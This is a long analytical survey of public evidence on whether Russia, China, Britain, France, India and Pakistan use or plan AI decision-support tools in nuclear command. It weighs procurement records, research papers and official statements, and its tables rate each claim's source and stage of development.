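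These statements are at least two years old, and the war in Ukraine has since given the Russian military strong reasons to adopt AI. President Vladimir Putin has encouraged nuclear command upgrades and AI development in separate remarks, neither of which is a plan to put AI into nuclear command. In 2020 he told officials to keep upgrading nuclear command and control however advanced it already was, according to The Moscow Times (2020). In 2023 he compared the development of AI to the invention of the nuclear bomb, according to RUSI's *Struggling, Not Crumbling*.

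Russia opened the National Defence Management Centre in Moscow in 2014 to collect reports from across the armed forces, including the nuclear forces, and coordinate them. A large command centre with powerful computers is not evidence of an AI tool for advising on crises, though such a tool would fit naturally there. The word "automated" is not evidence either, because Soviet engineers were already using it for nuclear command equipment in the early 1980s.

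| Claim | Source and its strength | Stage of development | Crisis decision support? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The KGB scored Soviet against American power | Advisory Board, from intelligence sources; fairly strong, though Miles disputes that RYAN was operational | Fielded use, now ended | Yes |
| Russia can retaliate after losing its leaders | Podvig, from Soviet documents and insiders; strong | Fielded use | No |
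| The Urals bunker has an automatic mode | Khalin, who worked on the upgrade; fairly strong | Fielded equipment, with no evidence that Russia uses the mode | No |
| AI supports decisions on strategic nuclear forces | Russian International Affairs Council; weak | Stated interest at least; fielded use unproven | Possibly |
| AI is a tool for military decisions in general | Bendett, on the Defence Ministry; fairly strong | Research, with no nuclear programme identified | Only if staffs used it in a nuclear crisis |

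Procurement records may be the best hope of learning more. In 2024, Danwatch collected over two million Russian military documents from a public database, and they exposed building work at one of the country's most secret sites. But the orders Danwatch describes at the bunker are for things like cement, cable and drilling equipment, and a software contract might go through a different channel or have an uninformative title. The collection also predates anything Russia ordered in 2025 or 2026. Russian authorities have repeatedly tried to restrict access to the database, and later records will be harder to obtain if they succeed.

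## China: military decision-support research and the nuclear forces

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), have asked companies for AI that would forecast political crises and help commanders plan a response. PLA researchers have also published work on using AI to recognise incoming ballistic missiles. An AI tool for advising leaders in a nuclear crisis could use both, but no known public document shows that China is building one, or that either kind of AI informs the leaders who would decide on nuclear use.

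*AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, a survey by the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, finds that China has released limited official information about its nuclear command system but has published a good deal about AI and its military uses. Outsiders therefore rely on procurement notices, technical journals and American government reports, all of which are easy to read too much into.

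### What the PLA has asked companies to build

The most detailed evidence comes from *China's Military AI Wish List*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used a language model to translate the documents, then read a large subset themselves and checked the Chinese originals.

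Some of the requests were for software that would collect news, social media and business data to forecast social unrest, political tensions and natural disasters. One was for "trend prediction for certain types of events", including the direction they would take. Another was for a group of large AI models that would work together on video, images, speech, text and code from news and government sources. At least one was for a tool to help operational commanders with "programmatic planning" when a major international or domestic event occurred.

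The forecasting tools have a similar purpose to the KGB's RYAN programme, with web crawlers collecting much of the information that Soviet officers gathered abroad. The tools could count as crisis decision support if staffs consulted them during a standoff over Taiwan. But the decision-support requests that Probasco and colleagues describe don't mention nuclear forces, and a tool that predicts unrest and natural disasters has many uses outside a nuclear crisis.

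Most of the requests had small budgets, and many set deadlines of only three to six months. Probasco and colleagues think many were trials or prototypes, and they couldn't establish whether the PLA adopted any of the results. The total of 9,000 is a poor guide to the scale of decision-support work, because it includes requests for robots, virtual reality and smart manufacturing, and the researchers chose not to count requests by task. Their quotations would be hard to check, since the documents are no longer online and the researchers withheld individual citations because the material is sensitive.

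Some PLA requests for AI do lead to contracts. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* found that newer companies without a traditional defence role had won 764 such contracts, though state-owned companies still led AI-related procurement. These findings don't show that anyone won a contract for the forecasting tools.

### DeepSeek and simulated commanders

The PLA has also asked for language models, including those of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. One request was for a DeepSeek-enabled system to command a group of unmanned vehicles, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. Another was for a language model to collect information online about people the PLA might want to influence. Neither system would advise a leader in a crisis.

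According to the Irregular Warfare Center, the SIPRI survey describes a use that is a little closer to nuclear decision support, in which language models evaluate patterns of threats. But the Center lists this use beside AI for managing warships and for unmanned surveillance and strike, so it may well be a conventional tool. Although the survey covers nuclear postures, the systems in it are not necessarily all nuclear.

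*China and AI-Military Integration* (Yuan 2026) includes war-game simulation among the ways AI could benefit the Chinese military. In 2024, researchers at the Joint Operations College of China's National Defence University described an "AI commander" that takes charge of forces in large computer war games. The PLA has also requested software that supports deep reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, and that gives feedback on simulations directed by a human or a software agent.

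A simulated commander can fight far more battles than a human staff could, which would appeal to an army that hasn't fought a major war since 1979. But it learns from the rules of the game, so if the designers assumed that the United States would never use nuclear weapons over Taiwan, it would learn to take risks that might be disastrous in a real war. There is no public evidence that the PLA has used such a program to rehearse nuclear decisions.

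The pressure to adopt AI faster has grown since the American campaign in Iran. *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military* (Liu) reports that the PLA's official newspaper, *PLA Daily*, used the war to argue for quicker adoption. But *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, RAND, 2026) found that many PLA decision-makers were starting to recognise major obstacles, and that integrating AI might create weaknesses that opponents could exploit.

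### The early-warning network and the Rocket Force

AI is most likely to enter Chinese nuclear decisions through missile warning. Since 1964 China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and it can keep that promise by waiting until a nuclear weapon explodes on its territory before it retaliates. In *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), which it wrote for Congress, the US Department of War judges that China is moving towards an "early warning counterstrike". This is similar to launch on warning, in which a country retaliates before the incoming missiles land. A false alarm could then lead China to use nuclear weapons first while its leaders believed they were retaliating.

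The report gives several pieces of evidence:

- China probably added two infrared warning satellites in 2024 and early 2025.
- It has several large radars that can detect ballistic missiles thousands of kilometres away.
- It has probably loaded more than 100 silos, spread over three fields, with solid-fuel missiles. These need no fuelling before launch.
- In December 2024 it fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre, as it would have to do if it launched on warning.

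China has confirmed part of this in general terms. According to Arms Control Today, a government white paper in November 2025 described improvements to "strategic early warning" and to command and control. The American report's judgement about how China would use them is less certain, with repeated use of "probably" and "likely".

There is also a practical reason for doubt, since a missile can't deliver a nuclear counterstrike within minutes if its warhead is in a storage depot. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026) considers it unlikely that the leadership would hand warheads to the military in normal times, given the purge of senior officers. But it can reproduce the Pentagon's estimate of China's warheads only by assigning some to a significant number of the new silos. So either some silos hold armed missiles or the Pentagon's estimate may be too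 high. China might also keep the warheads separate from the missiles in peacetime and load them during a crisis. It would then start relying on fast warning at the most dangerous moment, with crews who had little experience running the system with live weapons.

### Why launch on warning needs fast attack characterisation

A state that launches on warning has to finish characterising an attack before the warheads arrive, while one that waits for an explosion can take longer. The Department of War cites reports that Chinese satellites can detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch and that an alert reaches a command centre within three to four minutes. The table shows how much time that might leave, assuming five minutes to send an order and fire the missiles. Both that figure and the flight times are rough assumptions.

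| | Missile from the United States | Missile from a nearby submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Alert reaches the command centre | Minute 4 | Minute 4 |
| Latest moment to send the order | Minute 25 | Minute 10 |
| Time to assess the alert and decide | 21 minutes | 6 minutes |

Waiting for a radar to confirm a satellite's warning would use up much of the 21 minutes, because a radar detects the missile much later than a satellite does. If the radar's range is 4,000 kilometres and the warhead travels at 7 kilometres a second, the warhead comes into range between nine and ten minutes before impact. By then it is past minute 20, and the leaders have used more than three-quarters of their time and have less than five minutes left.

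AI couldn't save much time by processing data faster, because at most two and a half minutes reportedly pass between detection and the alert. The greater temptation would be to use software that made the satellite warning seem reliable enough to act on before the radar had confirmed it, which would remove the check that does most to make an alarm believable.

Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, judge that China probably has no firm equivalent of the American two-source rule for confirming an attack. Their evidence includes papers by PLA-affiliated authors who used machine learning to combine readings from several sensors into one verdict on whether an object was a ballistic missile. Authors connected with a missile test complex at Korla, in Xinjiang, tried to make recognition faster and more automatic. Once software has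 merged the readings, an officer may find it hard to tell which sensor detected what.

Richter and Tom also see signs that the PLA values speed over caution. They cite a 2018 analysis of 904 technical Chinese writings on AI. The Chinese writers worried mainly about false negatives, such as missing a real attack, an emphasis American military analysts did not share. More recently, a director at a Rocket Force research academy won praise for removing security measures that slowed down command. Chinese engineers are clearly aware of the problem of false alarms, though, since researchers at the PLA's Air Force Early Warning Academy have studied what causes them in infrared satellites and how to suppress them.

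Some Chinese scholars have proposed using AI for more than nuclear warning. A 2025 article from the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organisation, describes a Chinese proposal from 2021 for AI to give commanders possible responses to nuclear and non-nuclear threats, which would be full crisis decision support. Other Chinese experts objected that there is too little good training data for nuclear warning, and that an opponent could feed the system misleading information or fake recordings of leaders. The proposal is evidence of interest among scholars, but it doesn't show that the government has adopted the idea.

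### Would distrust of officers keep AI out or bring it in?

Xi Jinping, China's leader, heads the Central Military Commission, the body that commands the PLA. His anti-corruption campaign has removed dozens of generals and admirals, including two commanders of the Rocket Force. The US Department of War says the removals have reduced the leadership's confidence in senior officers. That distrust could either encourage or discourage the use of AI.

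Xi's tight control over nuclear weapons could keep AI out, since a leader who won't normally let missile crews hold warheads seems unlikely to delegate part of a nuclear decision to software. Yuan finds that Chinese analysts have relatively little trust in AI for nuclear command. They want humans to remain central because AI can make errors that nobody can explain, shorten the time for decisions and rely on data that an opponent has corrupted. In 2021 a writer in *PLA Daily* cited the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 as reasons not to automate retaliation. In November 2024 Xi agreed with President Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

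This is good evidence that China doesn't want a machine to launch its missiles, but much weaker evidence about whether it wants one to give advice. A program that showed Xi what the satellites had detected might even strengthen his control, by giving him information that didn't depend on his generals.

Distrust of officers could therefore make AI more attractive. Probasco and colleagues report that the PLA sees decision-support software as a way to compensate for weaknesses in its officer corps. The Rocket Force may particularly need it, because in 2023 officers from the navy and air force took over some of its senior posts, and they presumably knew less about nuclear missiles than the people they replaced. False reports to leaders are another problem, which He Weidong, then a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, criticised in March 2024. Officers might find it harder to falsify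 data that came straight from sensors and equipment.

But the requests that Probasco and colleagues describe are mostly for tasks such as targeting, coordinating forces and tracking events. Officers' poor judgement may be a reason to give them software, but it isn't evidence that Xi wants similar software for himself. Corruption also gives leaders a reason to distrust machines. The Department of War links it to missile silos with malfunctioning lids, and a dishonest supplier could sell bad software just as easily.

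People who distrust their subordinates don't necessarily trust computers more. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) reports that players in an exercise for the US State Department had more confidence in human advice than in a machine's. This is only weak evidence about Chinese leaders, who have different reasons to doubt the people around them.

On balance, the evidence fits the view that China would allow AI in warning and staff work but keep the launch decision with Xi. If so, both arguments are partly right, because distrust would limit who can order a launch and also encourage the use of software that checks or replaces officers' reports. The weakness is that Xi would have full authority over the decision but depend on AI for much of what he knew about the attack. No public source shows how far China has moved towards this arrangement.

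### When a journal article becomes a "programme"

Western analysts often have to work from Chinese technical papers and can easily conclude too much from them. The Korla paper shows that people connected with the PLA worked on recognising ballistic missiles automatically, but not that their method worked on real warning data, that the PLA paid to develop it further, or that a warning centre uses it. The intended use could also be missile defence, which needs much the same software.

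Richter and Tom base part of their conclusion on what the papers leave out. They found many technical remedies for false alarms but few proposals for political or regulatory safeguards, so they suspect that the PLA prefers technical ones. But engineers usually write about technical problems, and a rule about which sensors must agree before anyone alerts Xi would probably be secret. The same reasoning would give the wrong answer for the United States, where the Pentagon has openly asked for a fusion engine but the two-source rule remains in force. Richter and Tom acknowledge that outsiders can't judge China's rules with high confidence.

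A Chinese article about AI in nuclear command may not be about China. Yuan notes that PLA analyses of American and Russian programmes are available in public journals, and a hurried reader could mistake a summary of STRATCOM's plans for a description of China's. A sentence in Yuan's own paper could be misread in the same way. Yuan writes that nuclear command systems "increasingly rely on expert systems" and deep learning, but doesn't specify whose systems, and the supporting note cites a commentary on a news site and a 2021 journal article. Elsewhere, Yuan writes that public information about AI in China's nuclear forces is hard to find.

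Translation can also be ambiguous. Probasco and colleagues warn that the Chinese word for "target" in a request about satellites can simply mean an object a sensor detects. In the same documents, "algorithm" might refer to AI or to ordinary orbital mechanics.

These mistakes could matter because governments react to what they think their rivals are doing. Yuan argues that the major nuclear powers are pursuing AI for nuclear command because each assumes the others are too. An American official who mistook a Chinese journal article for evidence of a Chinese programme could use it to justify an American programme.

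In the table, a published request for proposals counts as the prototype or contract stage, even where nobody knows whether a contract followed.

| Activity | Evidence | Stage of development | Connection with nuclear forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting world events and planning responses | PLA requests studied by Probasco and colleagues | Prototype or contract | None stated, though staffs could use it in a nuclear crisis |
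| DeepSeek for commanding unmanned vehicles | PLA request described by the Emerging Technology Observatory | Prototype or contract | None stated |
| Simulated commanders for war games | Research at the National Defence University | Research | None known |
| AI that fuses sensor data to recognise ballistic missiles | PLA-affiliated papers cited by Richter and Tom | Research | Direct, if the warning network adopted it |
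| Early-warning satellites and radars | US Department of War | Fielded use, with the role of AI unknown | Direct |
| AI that proposes responses to a nuclear threat | Chinese scholars' writing described by the Jamestown Foundation | Interest among scholars, with no official commitment | Direct |

Richter and Tom suggest that the missile-warning work would be less worrying if, for example, documents showed that a fused verdict only supports the officers' assessment and is not the basis for a launch, or if the satellites and the radars had separate algorithms, so that each could still contradict the other. Richter and Tom found few such signs in Chinese journals, but these are also among the details China is least likely to publish.

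## Britain and France: stated policy and defence AI programmes

Britain is paying for AI tools to support military decisions, but its published plans don't give any of them a nuclear task, and ministers won't say whether its nuclear forces use AI. French officials have endorsed AI for planning operations and comparing courses of action, but have said little in public about nuclear uses. Both countries have less need than the United States, Russia or China for software that assesses an attack within minutes, because they rely mainly on submarines, which an attacker would struggle to find.

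### Who decides, and how long they can wait

Only the prime minister can authorise the use of British nuclear weapons. The navy has four submarines armed with Trident missiles, according to the Ministry of Defence guide *The UK's nuclear deterrent* (August 2026). Britain has kept at least one nuclear-armed submarine on patrol at all times since April 1969. In France, the president holds launch authority. The country has four similar submarines and a smaller number of missiles carried by aircraft.

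Britain and France have no missile silos, so their leaders don't face the pressure an American president may feel to launch land-based missiles before incoming warheads destroy them. If missiles seemed to be heading for London, the prime minister could wait to see whether they landed, find out who had fired them, and order retaliation hours or days later. A false alarm would probably pass without a launch. Britain could still retaliate if the prime minister were killed, because each new prime minister writes sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. Prime ministers make that decision in peacetime, when they don't need fast advice.

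This removes much of the case for rapid warning software, but waiting is safe only while the submarine stays hidden, and when just one is on patrol, an opponent has only one to find. Aircraft are also easier to attack than submarines because they operate from known airfields. Britain is buying at least 12 F-35A jets for NATO's nuclear mission, although their nuclear weapons would be American and stay under American control, as the defence minister Coaker (2026) said in *Armed Forces*.

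More importantly, these leaders might face nuclear decisions other than retaliation. Neither country rules out using nuclear weapons first, and French doctrine allows for a single warning strike to convince an enemy to stop. A president considering that strike might have days to decide, and would want to know how the enemy would respond. *AI and nuclear command control and communications* suggests that states with a first-use option might value AI for rapid decision support. This is a guess based on doctrine, and the study doesn't identify a British or French programme of that kind. But it shows why submarines reduce the demand for advice about warnings much more than the demand for advice about an opponent.

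### The British promise of "human political control"

The Ministry of Defence's 2022 *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* promised that "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", Britain would always maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons. This wording leaves room for AI in those systems. It rules out a machine that launches missiles on its own, but a prime minister who relied on an AI assessment of the enemy's intentions would still have political control. The promise Britain made jointly with the United States and France in 2022 is stricter on this point, because it also covers actions critical to "informing" a nuclear decision.

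The strategy warns of "machine-speed escalation" but also suggests that AI could improve strategic stability through "more complex modelling, better-informed decision-making" and a lower risk of miscalculation. This is probably the closest British policy comes to endorsing decision support in a nuclear crisis. The passage appears under the heading "AI, strategic systems and deterrence", so *AI and nuclear command control and communications* goes too far in concluding that Britain doesn't explicitly link AI with nuclear weapons. Still, the passage describes a possible benefit and doesn't mention a project, so it is evidence of stated interest at most.

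In December 2023 a House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems called for a much stricter policy, urging the government to lead international efforts to prohibit AI in nuclear command, control and communications. *Aspiration vs reality*, UK Parliament's summary of the committee's findings, gives some of the reasons: an attacker could hack an AI tool or corrupt its training data, and users could mistake its statistical correlations for facts. These objections apply to AI advice as well as to automatic launch. But the committee's chair, Lord Lisvane, took a slightly different position in an interview with Army Technology. He accepted that intelligence gathered with AI might feed into political and military decisions at a tense moment, but warned that "consigning decisions" to AI risked escalation.

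The government neither accepted nor rejected the proposed ban. The Ministry of Defence's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024) repeated the promise of human political control and said Britain would keep promoting international dialogue about AI and strategic risk. By contrast, it explicitly refused to adopt the committee's proposed definitions of autonomous weapons, partly because others might use a definition as the starting point for a ban. Officials may have had the same worry about nuclear command, where a broad ban could cover software already in use, or they may have avoided the subject, as ministers usually do.

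### What ministers have told Parliament

MPs and members of the House of Lords have since asked about AI and nuclear weapons several times. The most direct question came in February 2025, when a member of the Lords asked what work was under way to integrate AI into nuclear command, control and communications, and who was doing it. Coaker (2025), in *Nuclear Weapons*, replied that the government doesn't discuss detailed nuclear command matters, but said that research was under way to "identify, understand, and mitigate" the risks of AI in "sensitive applications". His answer doesn't make clear whether this research concerns nuclear systems. If it does, it might be preparation for using AI in nuclear command, or it might help officials decide against it.

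Three months later another member asked whether AI had supported routine nuclear operations or nuclear policy. The defence minister Pollard (2025), in *Nuclear Weapons*, did not say yes or no, although a "no" would have revealed little about how the forces work. He promised human political control "regardless of any potential application" of AI in strategic systems. The word "potential" is not good evidence that there was no application yet, because this was a stock reply. Pollard (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons*, repeated it word for word in February 2026 in response to a different question, about safeguards for AI in the submarine force.

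The ministry is secretive about other AI projects too. When a member asked about the scope of an AI cyber-defence project, Pollard (2026), in *Electronic Warfare*, said that the ministry doesn't routinely give detailed commentary on AI projects. Its refusal to discuss nuclear uses is therefore poor evidence that it is hiding any.

Budgets are also of limited help. The Lords committee asked for annual figures on defence AI spending, but the Ministry of Defence replied that these would be very hard to produce because AI costs are usually part of larger programmes. It compared the task to pricing the AI in a smartphone. A nuclear command upgrade could therefore include an AI planning aid without a separate budget line for it.

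### Decision tools since the 2025 defence review

Britain's Strategic Defence Review of 2025 called for a rapid shift towards AI and autonomous weapons. The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Investment Plan*, published in June 2026, sets out how the government will pay for it over four years.

The Digital Targeting Web, the largest of the relevant projects, will connect sensors, the people who choose targets, and weapons. The Ministry of Defence's *UK to deliver pioneering battlefield system and bolster cyber warfare capabilities* put its cost at more than £1 billion when ministers announced it, and the 2026 plan allocates £1.8 billion. In May 2026, hundreds of soldiers took part in an exercise that used the web, according to Rozouvan's *UK DIP 2026* (2026). Like Maven, which NATO also uses in its own version, the web is a conventional tool that could affect a nuclear crisis by suggesting targets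 that support an opponent's nuclear forces.

Project FRONTIER is the most interesting programme for nuclear decisions because the plan describes it as the "enduring means for decision support applications across Defence at all classifications". Taken literally, that includes the secret levels at which nuclear planners work. But being able to handle secrets doesn't mean it has a nuclear role, and the plan keeps nuclear spending in a separate, ring-fenced budget. FRONTIER would be a natural place to build a nuclear crisis tool if ministers wanted one, but nothing in the plan suggests they have asked for one.

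A new team called Taskforce RAID (Rapid AI Delivery) will work in sprints of six to nine months. Two of its four assignments are to automate parts of military planning and to combine intelligence quickly for "predictive analysis". It reports to the chief of the defence staff, the prime minister's main military adviser, so its products could reach the prime minister quickly in a crisis. The plan doesn't say they would be used for nuclear advice.

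| Project | Funding over four years | Purpose | Stage of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Targeting Web | £1.8 billion | Finding targets and choosing how to attack them | Prototype, used in an army exercise |
| Project FRONTIER | £100 million, shared with other AI work | Decision support across defence | Funded programme, with no list of fielded tools |
| Taskforce RAID | £100 million | Planning, intelligence, drone swarms and the electromagnetic picture | Funded development |
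| Land AI C2 | £80 million | Helping army commanders decide faster | Concept |
| NEXUS | Part of a wider air-defence budget | Command decisions in air and missile defence | Funded, stage unclear |

The plan can make these projects sound more advanced than they are. Two weeks after it appeared, the Ministry of Defence described Land AI C2 in a parliamentary answer, *Armed Forces* (2026), as an early-stage concept with no programme name yet.

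NEXUS, a cloud-based system that uses AI to help commanders defend against aircraft and missiles, is the programme closest to missile warning. The government is also building a new operations centre for air, space and missile defence, where officers might be among the first in Britain to see signs of a nuclear attack. But their job would be to shoot missiles down, and the plan doesn't connect NEXUS with advice to the prime minister.

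AI could also affect British nuclear decisions through American warning data. Britain has no missile-warning satellites and relies on the United States for this data. If the data passes through the new American ground software, which its developer says uses machine learning throughout, a British leader could receive a warning that AI had helped produce. This would require no British programme or contract, so a search of British budgets wouldn't reveal it.

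SPOTTER, an older intelligence project, could also be useful in a nuclear crisis. The 2022 strategy says it uses machine learning to find objects in classified satellite images and can watch chosen sites around the clock for changes. Analysts could use it to monitor a missile base or a submarine port, though the strategy doesn't mention this use. This is the sort of AI-gathered intelligence that Lisvane thought might reach leaders.

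### Are British nuclear command systems getting AI?

Britain is replacing its missile submarines and designing a new warhead, so it would be a convenient time to modernise the systems that carry the prime minister's orders. The investment plan's nuclear chapter mentions neither those systems nor AI. It gives a total of £63.6 billion for the nuclear programme over four years, excluding most staff costs, and the four items it lists come to about £62 billion:

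- submarines, including their maintenance and infrastructure: £47 billion
- warheads: £13 billion
- nuclear fuels: £1.7 billion
- skills: £290 million

That leaves roughly £1.6 billion, some of which may be due to rounding. Spending on command systems could be in this remainder, in the submarine figure, or outside the published plan, which leaves out some "highly sensitive" capabilities. The August 2026 guide to the deterrent doesn't mention AI either, but it is a short introduction for a general audience. These documents aren't detailed enough to show whether Britain is putting AI into nuclear command.

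### France

According to *AI and nuclear command control and communications*, official French sources see AI as useful for processing information, improving early warning, protecting communications, and "evaluating courses of action", which is decision support. But the study draws these views from documents about defence in general, and it found a "noticeable absence" of official discussion about AI in the nuclear domain.

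The study gives two explanations for the silence. One is that French officials considered current AI too immature to take seriously in nuclear doctrine. The other is that France has a conservative tradition of debate about deterrence, in which raising the subject of AI can look like a departure from settled policy. Under the first explanation, officials probably weren't building a nuclear adviser at the time, though they may have changed their minds as AI improved. Under the second, they might have stayed silent whether or not such work existed.

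French officials have given assurances that people will always have a role in nuclear decisions. Like the British formula, this wording allows software that advises them. The study reports that France worries less about AI itself than about other nuclear states relying on it too heavily or using it unethically. It also lists the ability to operate without AI in extreme situations among the measures for making the French armed forces resilient. A nuclear force that must still work after an attack has an obvious reason to want this ability, which would also limit how much French commanders could come to depend on an AI adviser.

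In *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, Saltini (2025) found that official documents on AI in the nuclear domain were still scarce, and judged the United States to be the most transparent of the five long-established nuclear powers.

Cooperation with Britain could create a new use for crisis tools. In the Northwood Declaration of 2025, the two governments said their nuclear forces were independent but "can be coordinated". According to the British guide, closer cooperation is expected to help the governments make coordinated decisions. In a confrontation with Russia, the prime minister and the president might want a shared assessment of what was happening and how Moscow would react to a joint signal. Software could help produce one, although the guide doesn't mention any plan for it.

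France also reorganised its military AI work in 2024, when it set up AMIAD, a defence ministry agency that develops AI for the armed forces. AMIAD makes it easier for France to build decision tools of every kind, as Project FRONTIER does for Britain. The agency's general mission isn't evidence of nuclear work, and *AI and nuclear command control and communications* can't show whether it has taken any on, because the paper's research dates from 2023.

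## India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea: what little is known

India's army used AI to assess threats and combine intelligence during its four-day conflict with Pakistan in May 2025. This is probably the clearest public case of AI decision support in a confrontation between two nuclear-armed states. The tools served conventional commanders, and no public evidence connects them with India's nuclear forces. Much less is known about Pakistan. Israel's AI targeting tools are well documented, but its government doesn't admit to having nuclear weapons. North Korean law provides for automatic nuclear retaliation, which is different from software that advises its leader.

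### India

India's Nuclear Command Authority has two parts. The prime minister chairs the Political Council, the only body that can authorise nuclear use. The national security adviser chairs the Executive Council, which "provides inputs for decision making" and carries out the Political Council's orders. SIPRI takes this description from a 2003 government statement, and Nautilus Institute's *Command and Control of Nuclear Weapons in India* found that no later government had released an updated doctrine. An AI tool for nuclear crises would fit most naturally in the Executive Council, whose job includes giving advice.

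Indian officials have said very little about whether they want an AI decision-support tool for nuclear crises. According to a SIPRI survey, a 2022 Indian government report on military AI covers robots, cybersecurity, logistics and much else but never uses the word "nuclear". Lora Saalman, who wrote the survey, also met a "concerted refusal to engage" when she raised the subject with Indian diplomats.

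The Indian army has been much more open about conventional war. On 7 May 2025 India began Operation Sindoor, a series of strikes on Pakistan after a terrorist attack in Kashmir. In October, Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni, who ran the army's information systems during the operation, described the software to reporters. According to Rediff's *How AI Led the Charge in Op Sindoor* (2025), the army used around 23 applications to build a shared picture of operations, intelligence and logistics. AI combined data from several kinds of sensor, and small language models helped to collate and analyse it. Sahni said AI also helped to assess threats and review the previous three hours. The joint control centre received heat maps showing where resources were most needed.

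This is fielded decision support. It is harder to say whether the confrontation was a nuclear crisis, because that depends on what the leaders thought. On 10 May Pakistan's military announced that the prime minister had called a meeting of the body that controls the country's nuclear weapons, and the defence minister then denied that any meeting was planned. Even if the leaders considered nuclear use a real possibility, the AI was helping army staffs fight a conventional battle. Joshi, writing for the Observer Research Foundation, a Delhi think tank, describes one of the main applications, Trinetra, as giving a unified picture at the "tactical and operational levels". Those levels are below the one where leaders would discuss nuclear weapons.

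One of the tools could still have affected nuclear forces. Engineers trained an electronic intelligence model on 26 years of data to identify Pakistani sensors and track the units they belonged to. ThePrint's *Op Sindoor is India's first AI-enabled operation* quotes Sahni as saying that the model could predict the location of "a gun or missile unit" with 94% accuracy, though Rediff reports him saying only that accuracy was over 90%. Neither account explains how the army measured this. If 94% is the chance that each predicted location is correct, the chance that 20 independent predictions are all correct is 0.94^20, or about 29%.

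A correct prediction could be dangerous too, since Pakistan has short-range missiles designed to carry nuclear warheads. If the software located a missile unit and an Indian commander attacked it, the attack might unintentionally destroy part of Pakistan's nuclear force. There is no report that this happened in 2025. Sahni said that humans stayed in the loop throughout, but he was a senior officer presenting his own service's software as a success, and no outside evaluation seems to be public.

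Since then, India has mostly planned more tools of the same kind. In July 2025, *Army plans rollout of AI by 2026-27* (Dutta, 2025) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the army had a roadmap including combat simulations, chatbots and language models to condense long reports. The defence ministry's official 15-year roadmap, described in ThePrint's *Nuclear-propulsion systems to next-gen tanks*, includes AI tools for information warfare. The "nuclear" in that headline refers to ship engines. Sahni also promised a military language model within six months of his October briefing, but it isn't clear whether the army met that deadline. In February 2026, the army released its own decision-support applications at a seminar on wargaming, according to a government release listed in *Newspaper Clippings* (2026), a digest from DRDO, India's defence research organisation.

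The largest commitment came in October 2026, when the headquarters that coordinates India's three services signed a memorandum of understanding with Sarvam, an Indian AI company. Business Standard's *Sarvam to build AI framework for Army, Navy and Air Force* (2026) lists decision support, target acquisition and data fusion among its main areas, with humans overseeing operational decisions. All three services will have access to the same underlying models. The agreement runs for five years, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Inks 5-Year Pact With Defence Ministry For AI Projects* (2026). Neither report mentions nuclear weapons or Strategic Forces Command, which manages India's nuclear forces. The agreement also covers "tri-service" organisations under the coordinating headquarters, but that wording doesn't show that the command is included, even though it draws on all three services.

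In February 2025 the director of an Indian missile laboratory said it was using AI to streamline production of missiles, including the Agni series, which can carry nuclear warheads. This use is far removed from decisions in a nuclear crisis. SIPRI also lists language models and software for evaluating threat patterns among India's capabilities, and suggests that these could have uses in nuclear planning. But Saalman concludes that India's AI-related weapons advances are "not strongly nuclear-related".

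India (2026) gave its official position on AI in nuclear command in two sentences of a statement to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in February. It acknowledged that using AI in nuclear command and control "raises questions", and said that "the decision to use nuclear weapons would be taken by humans". This position still allows the Executive Council to use AI when it prepares its advice. Ballawar (2026), in *Human Control and India’s Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI*, cites India's framework for testing the trustworthiness of defence AI as evidence that the government intends to put the principle of human control into practice. But the framework covers defence in general, and its existence doesn't show that anyone has applied it to a nuclear system. The public evidence doesn't show that the government has even stated an interest in AI for nuclear decision support.

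### Pakistan

Pakistan's prime minister chairs the National Command Authority, which oversees the country's nuclear weapons. The Strategic Plans Division is the authority's secretariat. A constitutional amendment in 2025 created the post of chief of defence forces, held by the army chief, Asim Munir, and led to a new four-star commander for the strategic forces. The prime minister appoints that commander on Munir's recommendation.

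Writers disagree about how much this matters. A commentary in Asia Times argues that nuclear command remains centralised and essentially unchanged. StratNews Global, an Indian outlet, repeats unconfirmed talk that the civilian-led authority will now have only an "informational" role, with operational control elsewhere. If this is true, the person who most needs advice in a crisis might be a general rather than the prime minister.

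No AI decision-support tool for Pakistan's nuclear forces is publicly known, and there is little evidence of such tools in its conventional forces either. The air force opened a centre for AI and computing in 2020. According to CW Pakistan, the national AI policy that the cabinet approved in July 2025 is about training a million AI professionals by 2030 and funding private companies. Nobody on the Pakistani side seems to have given an account of AI in the May 2025 conflict comparable to Sahni's. In a submission to the United Nations, Pakistan listed command and control and decision support among the military uses of AI, but it was describing armed forces in general.

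The lack of public evidence is a poor basis for concluding that these tools don't exist. *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) reports less confidence in its estimates for Pakistan than in those for most other nuclear states, because accurate data are scarce. If outsiders struggle to count missiles, they are unlikely to notice new software on a planner's computer.

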